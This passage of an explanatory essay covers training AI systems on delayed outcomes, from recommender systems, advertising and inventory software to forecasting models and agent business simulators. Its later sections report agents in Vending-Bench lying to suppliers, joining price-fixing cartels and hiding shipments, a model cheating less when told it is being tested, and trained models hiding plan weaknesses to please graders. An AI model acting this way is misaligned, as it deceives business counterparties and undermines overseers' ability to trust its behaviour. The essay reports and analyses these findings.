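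The first test gave each person a single recommendation. For 63% of people, the methods under test did not all pick the same podcast. Among them, the new method led to fewer first listens but 81% more minutes with the recommended podcast over 60 days. A later nine-week test changed a whole row of recommendations, and total podcast listening in week eight rose by 1.7%. The 1.7% is a better guide to what the change was worth to Spotify because it covers all podcasts on the app, not just the recommended one.

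*Reinforcement Learning for Slate-based Recommender Systems* (2019) describes a live test on YouTube in which the software ranked videos by predicted engagement over a user's later visits, while the old version counted only the immediate response.

In spring 2025, Pinterest tested a newer system that learned which saved images people would return to. *Save, Revisit, Retain* (2025) reports a small gain from the test, which had about 12 million users in each group.

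| System | Action | Reward | Delay | Measured gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spotify | Suggest an unfamiliar podcast | Days on which the listener plays it | 60 days | 1.7% more podcast listening in week eight |
| Pinterest | Choose related images | Return visits to saved images | Up to 7 days | 0.95% to 1.42% more clicks on return visits |

A 1% gain can be worth a lot to a company with hundreds of millions of users, and such a company has enough users to detect it, while a firm with 1,000 customers does not.

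### Purchases that come after the click

The delay is simpler in advertising software, where the action is showing an advert and the reward is a purchase, which may come weeks after the click. Software trained on yesterday's clicks will badly underestimate how well its adverts work if it counts everyone who hasn't bought yet as a failure. But if it waits 30 days to count purchases, it will always be a month out of date.

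A common solution is to learn how long purchases take and correct for those still to come. Suppose old records show that 40% of purchases arrive within a day of the click. If yesterday's 1,000 clicks have produced 12 purchases so far, the software estimates a final total of 12 / 0.4 = 30. It can also correct each click separately. If p is the chance of an eventual purchase and F is the share of purchases that have normally arrived by now, the chance that someone who hasn't bought yet still will is:

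p × (1 − F) / (1 − p × F)

With p at 3% and F at 40%, this is about 1.8%. The software can train on that figure instead of zero, then replace it with the actual result when the purchase happens or the 30 days run out.

Software that predicts an advert's total purchases from its first-day purchases fails when the advert changes how soon people buy. Suppose the software assumes that 40% of purchases come on the first day. If an advert that announces "sale ends tonight" brings in 24 purchases that day, the software would predict 60 in total, but there might be almost none after the first day. The company would discover the error within a month, much sooner than it would learn that an acquisition was a mistake.

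*Impatient Bandits* (2023) applies a similar idea to podcasts on Spotify. The software starts with a rough estimate of how much long-term listening a podcast will generate and updates that estimate with each day of partial results. This lets it drop a weak podcast long before the full result is available. The paper tests this on recorded listening data.

### Why a retailer can replay old demand

Retailers wait to see the results of their stock orders, since deliveries take weeks and demand changes in the meantime. Unlike most decision makers, though, they can use last year's demand to calculate what would have happened under a different ordering policy, because customers mostly decide what they want without knowing how much the retailer has ordered.

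Suppose customers wanted 100, 60 and 120 units of a product in three successive weeks. A shop that received 90 units a week would have sold 270 in total and ended with none left. With 110 units a week it would have sold 280 and ended with 50 left. Anyone who knows the demand can calculate both results without trying either policy.

*Deep Inventory Management* (Madeka, Torkkola and colleagues, 2022) describes training a system at Amazon to decide how many units to order each week. Its reward was revenue from sales minus the cost of buying stock. The researchers replayed two years of records covering 80,000 products. Even with only two possible orders a week, there are about 67 million possible sequences of orders over 26 weeks. In most reinforcement learning problems, a system might have to try a huge number of these sequences, but here the researchers could score any of them using the same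 demand records.

The sales records left out some demand, because a product can't sell after it runs out. Amazon could still see how many people viewed the product's page. If 1,000 views led to 60 sales while the product was in stock, another 500 views after it sold out suggest 30 lost sales, and the corrected demand is 90. This assumes that people who view a sold-out product are about as likely to want it as people who view it while it is in stock.

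Madeka and colleagues then ran a 26-week randomized trial on 10,000 products at Amazon. The system held about 12% less stock than the company's existing method, with a margin of error of 6 percentage points, and revenue did not clearly change.

The replay wrongly assumed that suppliers always delivered everything Amazon ordered, and Madeka and colleagues warned that such errors could make the wrong policy look best. *Learning an Inventory Control Policy with General Inventory Arrival Dynamics* (2023) reports three later trials at a large online retailer. In one, the system made no clear difference to the reward. In the other two, a system trained with a better model of how orders arrive raised the reward by 3.5% and 2.7%.

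Alibaba has since fully deployed a similar system on its shopping site Tmall. According to *DeepStock* (2026), in April 2025 international products spent an average of one day less in stock and domestic products two days less, with no clear change in how often they ran out. Alibaba estimates that this saves about 13.3 million RMB a year in capital costs. The figures come from comparing the system's real results with a replay of the old method, so they depend partly on the replay's accuracy. At Amazon, Maggiar, Eisenach and colleagues (2025), in *Structure-Informed Deep Reinforcement Learning for Inventory Management*, extended the approach to harder cases such as perishable goods and products with two suppliers.

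### Why nobody can replay a price rise

The same records are much less useful for choosing a price. A shop that sold 100 units at $10 can work out how many it would have sold with only 80 in stock, but not how many people would have paid $12, because nobody was offered that price. Amazon's prices often follow those of its competitors, so Madeka and colleagues treated price as outside the system's control and left it as it was in the records.

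Competitors may also respond to a price rise by raising their own prices or advertising to annoyed customers, and the old records don't show how they would respond to a price the company never charged. Entering a market is even harder to replay, because the company has no customers there and its arrival gives the existing firms a reason to cut prices. To replay such a decision, somebody has to build a simulated market and guess how everyone in it would react.

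Companies can get some of the missing evidence by charging randomly chosen customers different prices. Sigerson and colleagues report that Airbnb's tests of pricing software typically last four months. But such a test can't show how competitors would respond if the company changed the price for everyone.

### What happens when software pushes on a surrogate

A surrogate that has predicted long-term results well can stop predicting them once software optimizes for it. One expert gave Sigerson and colleagues the example of a company that might notice that people active on day seven tend to be active on day 60. If it then sends everyone a notification every seven days, activity on day seven will rise, but the notification has nothing to do with why those earlier users stayed.

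Suppose a company tries 100 changes whose true benefits typically vary by 1 point, and its surrogate is typically wrong by 1 point as well. The change with the highest score will show a gain of about 3.5 points on average, and half of that, about 1.8 points, will be real. If the software then finds ways to raise the surrogate without helping customers, and the typical error grows to 3 points, the highest score will more than double to about 7.9, but the real gain will fall by more than half to about 0.8.

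The most reliable remedy is to withhold the changes from some users for a long time. In *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads*, Collis describes how platforms such as Facebook keep a holdout group that gets none of the new features they test, to measure the combined effect of many changes over the years. If the surrogate has risen steadily but the holdout group is just as loyal as everyone else, the surrogate no longer predicts loyalty. But holdout groups are expensive to maintain, and the people in them miss out on real improvements.

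Companies can also refit the surrogate as new long-term results arrive. Netflix built a new measure from its past experiments, checked it against 123 of them, and had used it in 257 tests by the time of *Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments* (2025). But across many experiments, chance differences between groups make a refitted surrogate look more accurate than it is. If one group happens to contain more enthusiastic users, its early and late results will both look good, even when the change being tested did nothing. Sigerson and colleagues suggest randomly splitting each experiment's users into two halves and comparing the early results from one half with the late results from the other, so that the same users can't affect both.

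Choosing better surrogates also helps. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026) looks for early behaviour that predicts when someone who rarely visits will become a regular. It compares each person with their own recent habits, so that people who are always active don't dominate the results. It treats the best predictors only as candidates for a live test.

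Another remedy is to limit how far the software can move from policies that have already worked. DeepStock does this by steering its orders towards the classical rule of topping up stock to a target level, which also makes the orders easier for people to understand. The limit worsens results if the best policy is very different from the old one. But a surrogate is most likely to be wrong about large changes, because old records contain little information about policies nobody has tried.

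All these remedies need long experiments. Platforms with more than 10 million monthly users run 10,000 to more than 100,000 experiments a year, but Sigerson and colleagues found that many have too few long ones to build a surrogate from experiments alone. Teams also tend to stop a test early when a change looks terrible, so there is little evidence on how well surrogates detect the worst mistakes. An index with six early measurements needs at least six long experiments. A software company that tested one new price every two years would need 12 years to run them, and by then its customers and competitors would probably have changed.

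## Training language models on past outcomes and expert grades

A company that can't spend 12 years testing prices could still train an AI system on past decisions whose results are already known. Developers show a language model only what people knew on some past date, ask it to predict what happened next, and reward it for being right. Alternatively, they can ignore results and have experts grade the model's plan the same day.

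### Scoring a forecast

Suppose a software company raised its prices in January 2024. Developers give the model the company's accounts and the news up to that month, and ask how likely it is that more than 15% of customers will leave within a year. The model answers 70%. The developers then look up what happened and calculate the Brier score, for which lower is better:

Brier score = (stated probability − outcome)²

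The outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. If more than 15% of customers left, the model scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09. Otherwise, it scores 0.7² = 0.49.

A forecaster gets the best average Brier score by giving the true probability. If the true chance is 70%, these are the scores for four possible answers:

| Answer | Score if it happens | Score if it doesn't | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
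| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 70% | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.21 |
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.25 |
| 100% | 0 | 1 | 0.30 |

In reinforcement learning, the reward is the Brier score with a minus sign in front. Training then strengthens whatever reasoning led to good forecasts.

### Ten thousand bets from Polymarket

Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*. They trained a fairly small model, with 14 billion parameters, on 10,000 yes-or-no questions from Polymarket, a website where people bet on events. For each question, they picked a random date when betting was open and gave the model headlines from before that date. They later added 100,000 questions that another language model wrote from sources such as news articles. The model saw each question only once, in date order, because a second pass would have let it memorise the answers.

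They then tested it on 1,265 later questions, such as whether Apple would launch an iPhone SE on February 19. Calibration error is the average gap between the stated probabilities and how often the events happened:

| Forecaster | Brier score | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| The model before training | 0.215 | 0.089 |
| OpenAI's o1 | 0.202 | 0.093 |
| The trained model, seven runs combined | 0.190 | 0.062 |
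| Polymarket prices | 0.151 | 0.043 |

The trained model beat o1, a much larger model, but still did much worse than the market. In a simulation, the trained model's bets earned $52 on $433, but the untrained model's bets also made money, so the profit is weak evidence that the training helped.

GRPO, a standard training method, generates several answers to each question, subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, and divides the result by the spread of the rewards. Training with GRPO made the model badly overconfident. It put 39% of its forecasts below 10% or above 90%, many of them at exactly 0% or 100%.

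Suppose an event has a 90% chance of happening, and three answers say 90% while a fourth says 100%. The fourth answer scores 0.01 higher than the others if the event happens and 0.19 lower if it doesn't. Over ten such questions, it gains 0.09 and loses 0.19 on average, so training should discourage it. But dividing by the spread of the four scores makes every win and loss the same size, and the fourth answer wins nine times out of ten, so training pushes the model towards 100%.

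When Turtel and colleagues removed the division, only 8% of forecasts were that extreme. The model then sometimes wrote gibberish or switched into Chinese, and they reduced this by penalising such output. *AlphaBet* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that the same division can distort forecasts for questions with more than two possible answers.

### Getting more out of each result

Later projects have had similar success with other models. In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) improved a 32-billion-parameter model's Brier score by 27%, after which the model beat one seven times its size. *Curating the Future* describes an 8-billion-parameter model that matched much larger commercial models at forecasting events from May to August 2025.

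The model in *AlphaBet* learns to search for evidence as well as to forecast. It forecasts each event on several dates, so one result can be used to score many forecasts. A price rise that takes 20 months to judge could be used to score 20 monthly forecasts, but the same luck would affect all the scores.

American football has this problem too, since every play in a game shares one final score. *Verifiable Rewards for Calibrated Probabilistic Forecasting* (Singh, Reddy and Chopra, 2026) found that rewarding a model for the actual result after each play failed to teach it to estimate a team's chance of winning. Outcome training can improve calibration, as it did with the Polymarket questions, but whether it does depends heavily on the details of the training.

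Using old questions also risks look-ahead leakage, as in tests of start-up prediction. Developers can avoid it by asking about events that haven't happened yet. *FutureWorld* (2026) describes a system that generates about 2,000 such questions a day, stores the model's reasoning, and fills in the reward once the answer is known. This works well for questions that resolve within weeks. For a result that takes seven years, developers would have to wait that long or use a model whose training text ends seven years ago.

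### How models compare with the best human forecasters

In the newest comparison, from the forecasting website Metaculus, ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI systems by 0.26 points per question, a gap so small that it could easily be chance (Wilson, 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*). In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals had won by 20 points. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual AI system.

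In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. The institute had extrapolated that this would happen in November. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the AI systems are being compared with predictions the superforecasters made in 2024. That is a fair objection to ForecastBench, but Metaculus used current human forecasts and also found almost no gap.

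AI is now about as good as the best people at this kind of question, but it is less clear how much outcome training contributed. The top system on ForecastBench, from Cassi AI, combines several models and searches for recent information, and better searching may explain much of its success.

*The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that both human and AI superforecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. In summer 2026, they gave AI a 5% chance of solving one of mathematics' Millennium Problems that year, and it did so within months. One such miss proves little, but repeated errors in the same direction suggest that forecasters rely too much on the past when something new is happening. This weakness matters for strategy because founders entering new markets are often betting on something new.

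### When a good forecast is bad advice

Suppose 100 software companies have loyal customers and 100 have unhappy ones. A price rise lowers a company's chance of growing over the next two years from 80% to 70% if its customers are loyal, and from 30% to 20% if they are unhappy. Managers with loyal customers feel safer raising prices, so 80 of them do, compared with 20 of the other managers.

Of the companies that raise prices, 60% grow, compared with 40% of those that don't. If the records don't show how loyal the customers were, a model gets the best possible Brier score by forecasting 60% after a price rise and 40% without one. Those forecasts are perfectly calibrated, but a founder who used them to decide would raise prices and lower the company's chance of growing by 10 percentage points.

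Alexander distinguishes conditional forecasts, which predict what will follow if something happens, from causal forecasts, which predict what difference it will make. One way to get closer to a causal forecast is to ask for separate forecasts under many combinations of background conditions. Ten yes-or-no conditions give 1,024 combinations, which is far too many for a person but feasible for an AI. The method still depends on including the conditions that matter, and some of these, such as customer loyalty, may not be recorded.

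About a year before Alexander wrote, the Forecasting Research Institute found that models did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. It is now testing causal forecasts in Freeciv, a strategy game. Researchers can replay the game from a saved position with one thing changed, which they can't do with a company.

Rewarding a model for decisions is even harder than rewarding it for forecasts. If a company raised a price and the model would have kept the old one, the records don't show how the model's choice would have turned out. Developers can score only the cases where the model makes the same choice as the company, so the model gets no feedback on its most original ideas.

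### Investors who graded plans without knowing who wrote them

An expert can grade a plan that no company has tried, so grades don't have this gap. Grades can also show which part of a plan is wrong. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proves that, for some problems, a system that gets feedback on each step can learn exponentially faster than one that gets feedback only on the final outcome.

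To lower the cost of grading, experts can write a rubric, which is a list of criteria with points attached, and have another model apply it to thousands of plans. A rubric for plans to raise prices might give three points for estimating how many customers will leave and two for saying what would show that the plan had failed.

In *Artificial Intelligence and Strategic Decision-Making*, Csaszar, Ketkar and Kim (2024) tested whether investors like AI-written plans. They took ten applications to a European start-up programme, five accepted and five rejected. For each one, they gave GPT-3.5 the founder's description of the problem and had it write the rest. Then 250 people with investment experience each graded ten plans, seeing either the founder's or the AI's version of each. The researchers had corrected the spelling and grammar in the founders' plans so that mistakes wouldn't reveal which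 plans were theirs.

The AI's plans scored 0.14 standard deviations higher, and investors were 5 percentage points more likely to recommend them for the programme. The advantage came entirely from applications that the programme had rejected, and the two versions of accepted applications scored about the same. GPT-3.5 is now very old, and a current model would probably write much better plans.

Csaszar and colleagues also had the model grade 138 plans from a start-up competition. Its scores correlated at 0.52 with the judges' average scores. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the model and the judges' average agreed at 0.51, while individual judges agreed with each other at only 0.25. This comparison favors the model, because the average of several judges' scores is less erratic than any one judge's scores.

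Agreement of 0.25 between judges makes a single judge's grade a noisy reward. By the Spearman-Brown formula, the average of four such judges would have a reliability of 0.57, and the average of 16 would have 0.84. But averaging reduces only the errors that differ from judge to judge. If all 16 overrate confident founders, their average will overrate them too, even though it is very consistent.

### Whether good grades lead to good results

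The start-up programme study didn't measure what happened to the businesses. Evidence from elsewhere is mixed on whether scores predict how businesses will do. In the Nigerian business plan competition, judges' scores predicted survival no better than assuming that every business would survive. At the Chicago venture firm, scores for market and product helped predict which start-ups would raise more than $10 million.

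The review *Generative AI Use in Entrepreneurship* (2026) cites a study by Kleinert and Urbig in which AI evaluations distinguished start-ups that later raised money from those that didn't. But raising money partly depends on whether investors like a plan, so it can't show that their judgment is correct.

In *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs*, Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde (2026) point out that a model and an expert may agree because they share the same biases. They therefore compared forecasts by models and people with actual results, using 30 technology projects that were still raising money on Kickstarter. Given two projects, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, correctly predicted which would raise more 79% of the time. The best human forecaster, from a group of 346 managers and three investors, was right about 60% of the time.

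This is good evidence that models can judge some business proposals better than experienced people can, although 30 projects is a small sample, and luck probably raised the top model's score a little because it was the best of many. But Kickstarter backers pledge before they receive the product, so a misleading project page can raise a lot of money, and a model that predicts this is scored as correct.

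### What a model learns from graders who are easy to impress

The review cites an experiment in which people accepted more than half of the wrong answers an AI gave them. Suppose a model writes 100 business plans, of which 30 are sound. Graders approve 90% of the sound plans and 55% of the flawed ones, or about 66 plans. The model then learns to hide weaknesses behind detailed tables and confident language, so graders approve 85% of the flawed plans. Its approval rate rises from 66% to 87%, but it still writes only 30 sound plans per 100.

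A plan that includes the warning "a fifth of our customers may leave" will tend to score lower than one that omits it, so training discourages the model from disclosing such risks. This can happen without the model intending to deceive anyone.

Graders may be harder to impress when they do the same work themselves. METR's staff, who evaluate AI systems for a living, judged that none of the new evaluations that recent models designed were useful. But even experts can only spot the flaws they know about.

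Developers can reduce the problem by having graders score old plans without knowing how they turned out, then keeping only the rubric criteria that predicted success. They can also give points for things a grader can verify, such as correct arithmetic or a cheap test of the plan's weakest assumption. Such a test would produce new facts about the business that a grader can't get by reading the plan.

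### Whether AI needs records of long projects

Some people expect a lack of data to limit AI on long projects. Public text contains many finished strategy documents and case studies, but few records of the months of drafts, meetings, customer complaints and abandoned ideas behind them. A model trained on finished plans might learn what a good plan looks like without learning when to change one. If so, developers will have to buy or create records of whole projects, which could take years.

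AI companies are buying other companies' internal records. In August 2026, Google paid $10 million for the internal data of the bankrupt Spirit Airlines. The collection held about 1.9 billion emails, 664 million items from Microsoft Teams and 91 million other files, according to a court filing cited in SmarterArticles' *Your Commits Are for Sale* (2026). Newsroom America's *WIRED Reports Data Brokers Pitching Corporate Files to AI Labs* (2026) describes brokers offering companies one-off fees of $350,000 to $1.8 million for their documents and messages.

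These purchases show that AI companies expect the records to be useful, but not that the records are essential. Google paid only about half a cent per email, even if the whole price is assigned to the emails. No company has published a test of whether such data works better than the alternatives, according to Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Reports Rise of Startup Data Sales to AI Labs* (2026).

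Others expect broad knowledge and training on short tasks to carry over to long ones, and some experiments support this. *Curating the Future* found that training on forecasting questions also improved calibration on other popular tests. In an earlier version of that work, the training made a model less likely to invent facts. The models that outdid managers on Kickstarter were general models that had not been trained for the task. The best models can now finish software tasks that take people a working week, which makes it less likely that a lack of long records would stop progress early.

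The carry-over view seems stronger for executing long projects, though developers don't publish enough about their training data to settle the question. The view has much less support for strategy. The outcomes of the forecasting questions and Kickstarter campaigns were known fairly soon, and nobody has shown that getting better at these tasks improves a decision whose effects take two years to appear.

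Records of long projects wouldn't necessarily fill that gap either. A model could learn from them how a company noticed a problem, who objected and how long the company took to react. Many of the records for sale come from companies that failed, which could help correct the usual bias towards studying survivors, but a model also needs comparable records from companies that did well. Spirit's 1.9 billion emails contain the results of many small decisions, but they show how only one airline's strategy turned out.

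## AI agents running simulated and real companies

Developers can restart a simulated company from day one as often as they like, whereas Spirit Airlines can't go back and try another strategy. A computer can simulate a year of business in hours or days, so an AI system can get the final results of hundreds of companies instead of waiting for one. Developers can also run the same year twice with one decision changed. In a simulator, the software company's board could have seen what would have happened at the old price.

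If simulated customers leave when the price rises by 20%, they do so because a programmer wrote that rule. An agent that tries a thousand price rises in the simulation learns the programmer's assumptions about customers very accurately, but it learns about real customers only as far as those assumptions are right.

### Five hundred days at NovaMind

In CEO-Bench, a simulation built by Chen and colleagues, an AI agent runs NovaMind, a fictional company that sells software subscriptions, for 500 simulated days. NovaMind starts with $1 million and no customers, and the agent's score is the cash left at the end. If cash falls below zero, the company is bankrupt and the run stops.

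The agent has 34 tools for work such as setting prices, buying adverts, funding research and negotiating with large customers, and it can search 19 database tables. Customers fall into 26 groups, and every customer has a hidden budget and a hidden minimum quality for each price. The agent sees only what a real manager might see, such as sales, cancellations, support requests and complaints on social media.

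A price rise shows how the simulator creates delay. Each day it compares the quality a customer experiences with the quality that customer expects at the current price. The gap feeds slowly into the customer's satisfaction:

satisfaction today = λ × satisfaction yesterday + (1 − λ) × today's gap

If λ is 0.9 and a price rise changes the gap from +1 to −1, satisfaction stays above zero for six days. After that, unhappy customers start to damage NovaMind's reputation, so each dollar of advertising brings in fewer new customers. Existing customers decide whether to stay only once every 30 days, on their billing day. In the meantime, a competitor may improve its product or the economy may weaken, so the agent can't easily tell what caused a fall in sales.

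Chen and colleagues ran 16 models three times each. Here are some of the results:

| Manager | Cash after the best run | Bankruptcies in three runs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | $12.6 million | 1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $11.3 million | 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $2.4 million | 1 |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | $365,000 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | $75,000 | 0 |
| Grok 4.20 | Bankrupt | 3 |
| A fixed rule with no AI | $15.8 million | |

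Only the top three models ever finished with more than their starting $1 million, and newer versions have since replaced them.

Fable 5's best run looked bad at first. By day 30, Fable 5 had spent more than a third of its money on advertising, development and other costs, and had about $626,000 in cash left. An owner who judged it after a month might well have replaced it.

That run cost $265 in model usage fees. If there were very little to learn from slow feedback, 430,000 results would be enough, and at the same price they would cost about $114 million. An AI company could afford that, but nobody could watch 430,000 real start-ups for 500 days each and control what their founders tried.

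### What the best of three runs leaves out

GPT-5.6 Sol's score of $11.3 million is the best of three runs, which overstates how well it would do as a founder, who gets only one. Its other two companies went bankrupt around day 190. If bankruptcy counts as zero, its average was about $3.8 million.

Scoring a model by its best run also rewards gambling. A model that makes $12 million a third of the time and otherwise goes bankrupt would score $12 million in 70% of three-run tests, but an owner who used it once to run a company would have a 67% chance of losing everything.

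All the runs used the same random seed, the number that fixes a simulator's chance events, so Fable 5 faced much the same market each time. It still made $12.6 million in one run and went bankrupt on day 385 of another, mostly because it made different choices. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so two runs soon diverge. Because the test used only one seed, it can't show how any of these models would do in a different market.

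### A fixed rule that beat every model

The rule that made $15.8 million is simple. A company following it charges $12, $25 and $55 a month for three plans and concentrates on a single customer group. It spends $6,000 a day improving the product for that group and, from day 20, $750 a day on adverts. It cuts this spending only if cash falls to $100,000, and it never does market research or reads complaints.

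The rule may do well partly because early losses can't make it cut its spending. It kept investing through them, whereas Claude Opus 4.7 cut its spending early to protect its cash and ended its best run with only $70,620.

The comparison is unfair to the models, though. The rule used a table, hidden from agents, that shows which advertising channel works best for its customers. Chen and colleagues also tried 24 versions of the rule on the same seed they used to score the models, and reported the best one. Luck can account for much of the score of a rule chosen this way, as it did for the best model in the Product Hunt test.

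The $15.8 million result is good evidence that easily repeated simulation can find an excellent policy for one known market. The search covered 24 runs of 500 days, or about 33 years of business. Running the winning rule on several new seeds would show how much its success depended on that market. The rule may also be far from the best possible, since Chen and colleagues loosely estimate that a company with perfect information could finish with about $2.2 billion.

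### How much of the difficulty is delay

A shorter version of CEO-Bench ran for only 50 days, and the agents were told this. Every model tested still finished with less than it started with. Chen and colleagues conclude that models are weak at coordinating decisions even towards a short-term goal.

This evidence is weaker than it looks because the shorter game had the same delays. Customers still paid every 30 days, and research still took weeks. Making a profit by day 50 may be almost impossible, and if so, the right move was to spend very little.

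Chen and colleagues ran a more convincing test by removing NovaMind's competitor. The task became much easier for Claude Sonnet 4.6 even though the delays stayed the same, so much of the difficulty comes from having to keep up with a changing market.

Some models also failed to learn from data they already had. Each customer group responds best to one advertising channel, and an agent that guessed at random would put 20% of its money into the right one. Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 did better than random guessing, but Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Grok 4.20 did worse, even though the database showed where earlier customers had come from.

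The stronger models also targeted their development spending more precisely. Fable 5 spent 88% of its development money on improvements for particular customer groups, compared with 11% for Grok 4.20. This helps because the simulated competitor copies general improvements faster than specialised ones. A human strategist might also favour specialised improvements, but the strategy works here because Chen and colleagues wrote that difference in copying speed into the simulation's rules.

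The software around a model also affects its performance. Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol did worse when they worked through their makers' coding tools, Claude Code and Codex. The models took far fewer steps per simulated day in these tools, perhaps because the tools come with instructions meant for programmers.

### Contracts and vending machines

Other simulators keep only some of the difficulties. *YC-Bench* (He, Jain and colleagues, 2026) gives an agent $200,000 and a year to run a small simulated company that takes on contracts. About a third of the clients offer good money but, once the agent accepts, increase the work until the deadline is nearly impossible to meet. Missing a deadline costs 35% of the promised payment. (This benchmark is unrelated to the similarly named test that ranks Y Combinator start-ups.)

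The agent can identify these clients only from its own record of failures. That should be fairly easy, since the same action in the same situation always has the same result. Yet half of the 12 models took work from bad clients more often than if they had chosen at random. The agents could see only their last 20 turns and their own notes, and in two thirds of the runs they never wrote down a list of clients to avoid, so they lost the feedback they had received.

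Claude Opus 4.6 did best in YC-Bench, ending the year with an average of $1.27 million. Only five of the 12 models made a profit on average. These models date from early 2026, so current ones may well keep better notes.

The best-known test of this kind is *Vending-Bench 2*, from Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents in business. It gives a model $500 and a simulated vending machine in San Francisco to run for a year. The model finds suppliers, bargains by email, sets prices and handles refunds. Some suppliers try to cheat it, and honest ones can go out of business. A bad price shows up in the next day's sales, as He and colleagues point out, so the feedback is much quicker than in CEO-Bench.

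Scores in Vending-Bench 2 have risen quickly. 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a Chinese report on Andon's results, lists Gemini 4 Carbon at $16,484 and GPT-6 Astra at $15,515 in November, with Claude Fable 5.2 in 12th place at $9,628. Andon gives Astra's average a margin of error of about $1,100, so the order of the top two could be due to chance.

Some models have taken both CEO-Bench and Vending-Bench 2. Here are five of them:

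| Model | CEO-Bench, best of three runs | Vending-Bench 2, average |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | $12.6 million | about $5,700 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $11.3 million | $9,619 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | $70,620 | $10,937 |
| GLM 5.2 | $54,327 | $8,314 |
| GPT-5.5 | $33,260 | $7,524 |

Fable 5 ranks first of the five models in one simulator and last in the other. Differences in scoring methods and model settings may explain some of this, and the other models that took both tests might have more similar results on the two. But if a model's performance can differ this much between two simulated businesses, a high score in either is weak evidence of how well it would run a real company.

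### Lying to suppliers

Models in Vending-Bench 2 receive instructions stating that Andon will judge them "solely" on their bank balance after a year, and some treat this as permission to cheat.

Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports results from Vending-Bench and from Vending-Bench Arena, where several agents run competing machines at the same location. Claude Opus 5 proposed or joined a price-fixing cartel in all six of its Arena games. Its successor, Opus 5.5, considered collusion about 30 times and rejected it every time, but it lied to suppliers. In one run, it was paying $1.35 for a soda but told a new supplier that its current one charged $1.00, and the new supplier matched that price.

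GPT-6 Sol also lied, kept goods it hadn't paid for, and sold stock it had promised to withdraw. Grok 4.7 made it a written policy to hide duplicate shipments from suppliers. Models often misremember prices, so Andon counted a false statement as a lie only if the model could see the true figure or its reasoning showed it had made the number up.

Andon told these models to maximise profit but didn't train them. Training on the final balance could make the problem worse. On an order of 500 cans, the lie about soda prices would save $175, or 35% of the money the business started with. Reinforcement learning would strengthen whatever behaviour came before that saving, and the balance doesn't show whether the money was saved by lying or by honest bargaining.

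But lying isn't necessary for a high score. Andon reports that GPT-6 Astra never lied, and it earned much more than Opus 5.5, which averaged $9,235.

The simulator may also make dishonesty look more profitable than it is. Chen and colleagues criticise Vending-Bench because a language model plays the suppliers and can reward promises that a real business wouldn't believe. A real supplier might phone the competitor or warn others. The fixed end date has a similar effect, because the agent faces no consequences for cheating that a supplier would only discover after the simulation ends.

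Developers could fine the agent for each lie or broken promise, but they would need to detect both reliably. Otherwise the agent could learn to cheat where nobody checks, much as software learns to exploit other imperfect measures.

### Models that know they are in a test

Fable 5.2 recognised Vending-Bench 2 and recalled details from the paper about it, according to 新智元. It treated a supplier's bankruptcy as a possible trap and a customer's complaint as a possible test question. It placed orders too small for wholesale prices and paid 40% more than necessary for the same goods. Andon thought this caution explained only part of the poor result.

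Telling a model that it is being tested can also change how honestly it behaves. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), Fable 5.2 took a tempting dishonest shortcut in 34% of its attempts at a task. When the prompt included one more line telling the model that the task was part of a benchmark measuring behaviour, the rate fell to 7%. With the same line, the older Fable 5.1's rate fell only from 57% to 53%.

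peralice calls these results very tentative, and the task had nothing to do with running a shop. Still, they suggest that a clean record in a simulator may partly reflect the model's belief that someone is watching. An owner would want to know how it behaves when it thinks the suppliers are real.

### What simulators give away for free

Amazon's stock-ordering system is good evidence that practice in a simulator can carry over to a real business, but its simulator replayed real customers' demand.

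In CEO-Bench, the demand comes from a formula. Simplified, it is:

expected new customers = reputation × market conditions × (advertising spending × response rate + referrals)

An agent that buys enough adverts for a decent product will therefore get customers. Vending-Bench 2 makes this even easier, since customers come to the machine without any advertising. Neither test requires the agent to come up with a product that strangers want and then persuade the first of them to buy it. CEO-Bench reduces the product to a single quality score, because Chen and colleagues found no reliable way to judge an agent's ideas for new features. It also leaves out fundraising, security and legal compliance.

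Developers could make such training more robust by changing the formulas from run to run, so that no single theory of customers always works. An agent that still did well would have learned how to find out what kind of market it was in. But the developers would have invented all the markets, so the agent would still need a test with real customers.

### Vending machines in real offices

Real businesses run by AI agents do best where the customers are already there. Andon installed an AI-run vending machine at the San Francisco office of Anthropic, which makes Claude, about a year before Fortune (2026) interviewed Andon's co-founder Lukas Petersson. Petersson said the machine was doing so well after six months that it had become a bit boring, and that after a year he didn't think humans could do much better.

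Petersson's company builds these systems, so his praise needs some caution. The setting was a real business, but an unusually easy one, because the customers worked a few steps away and told the agent what they wanted. By August 2025, Andon Labs had seven such machines in the offices of AI and related companies, according to its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025). The agents chose the stock, prices and suppliers, and employees could ask them for products over Slack, an office messaging service. Andon's staff would restock the machines or help with orders for a fee.

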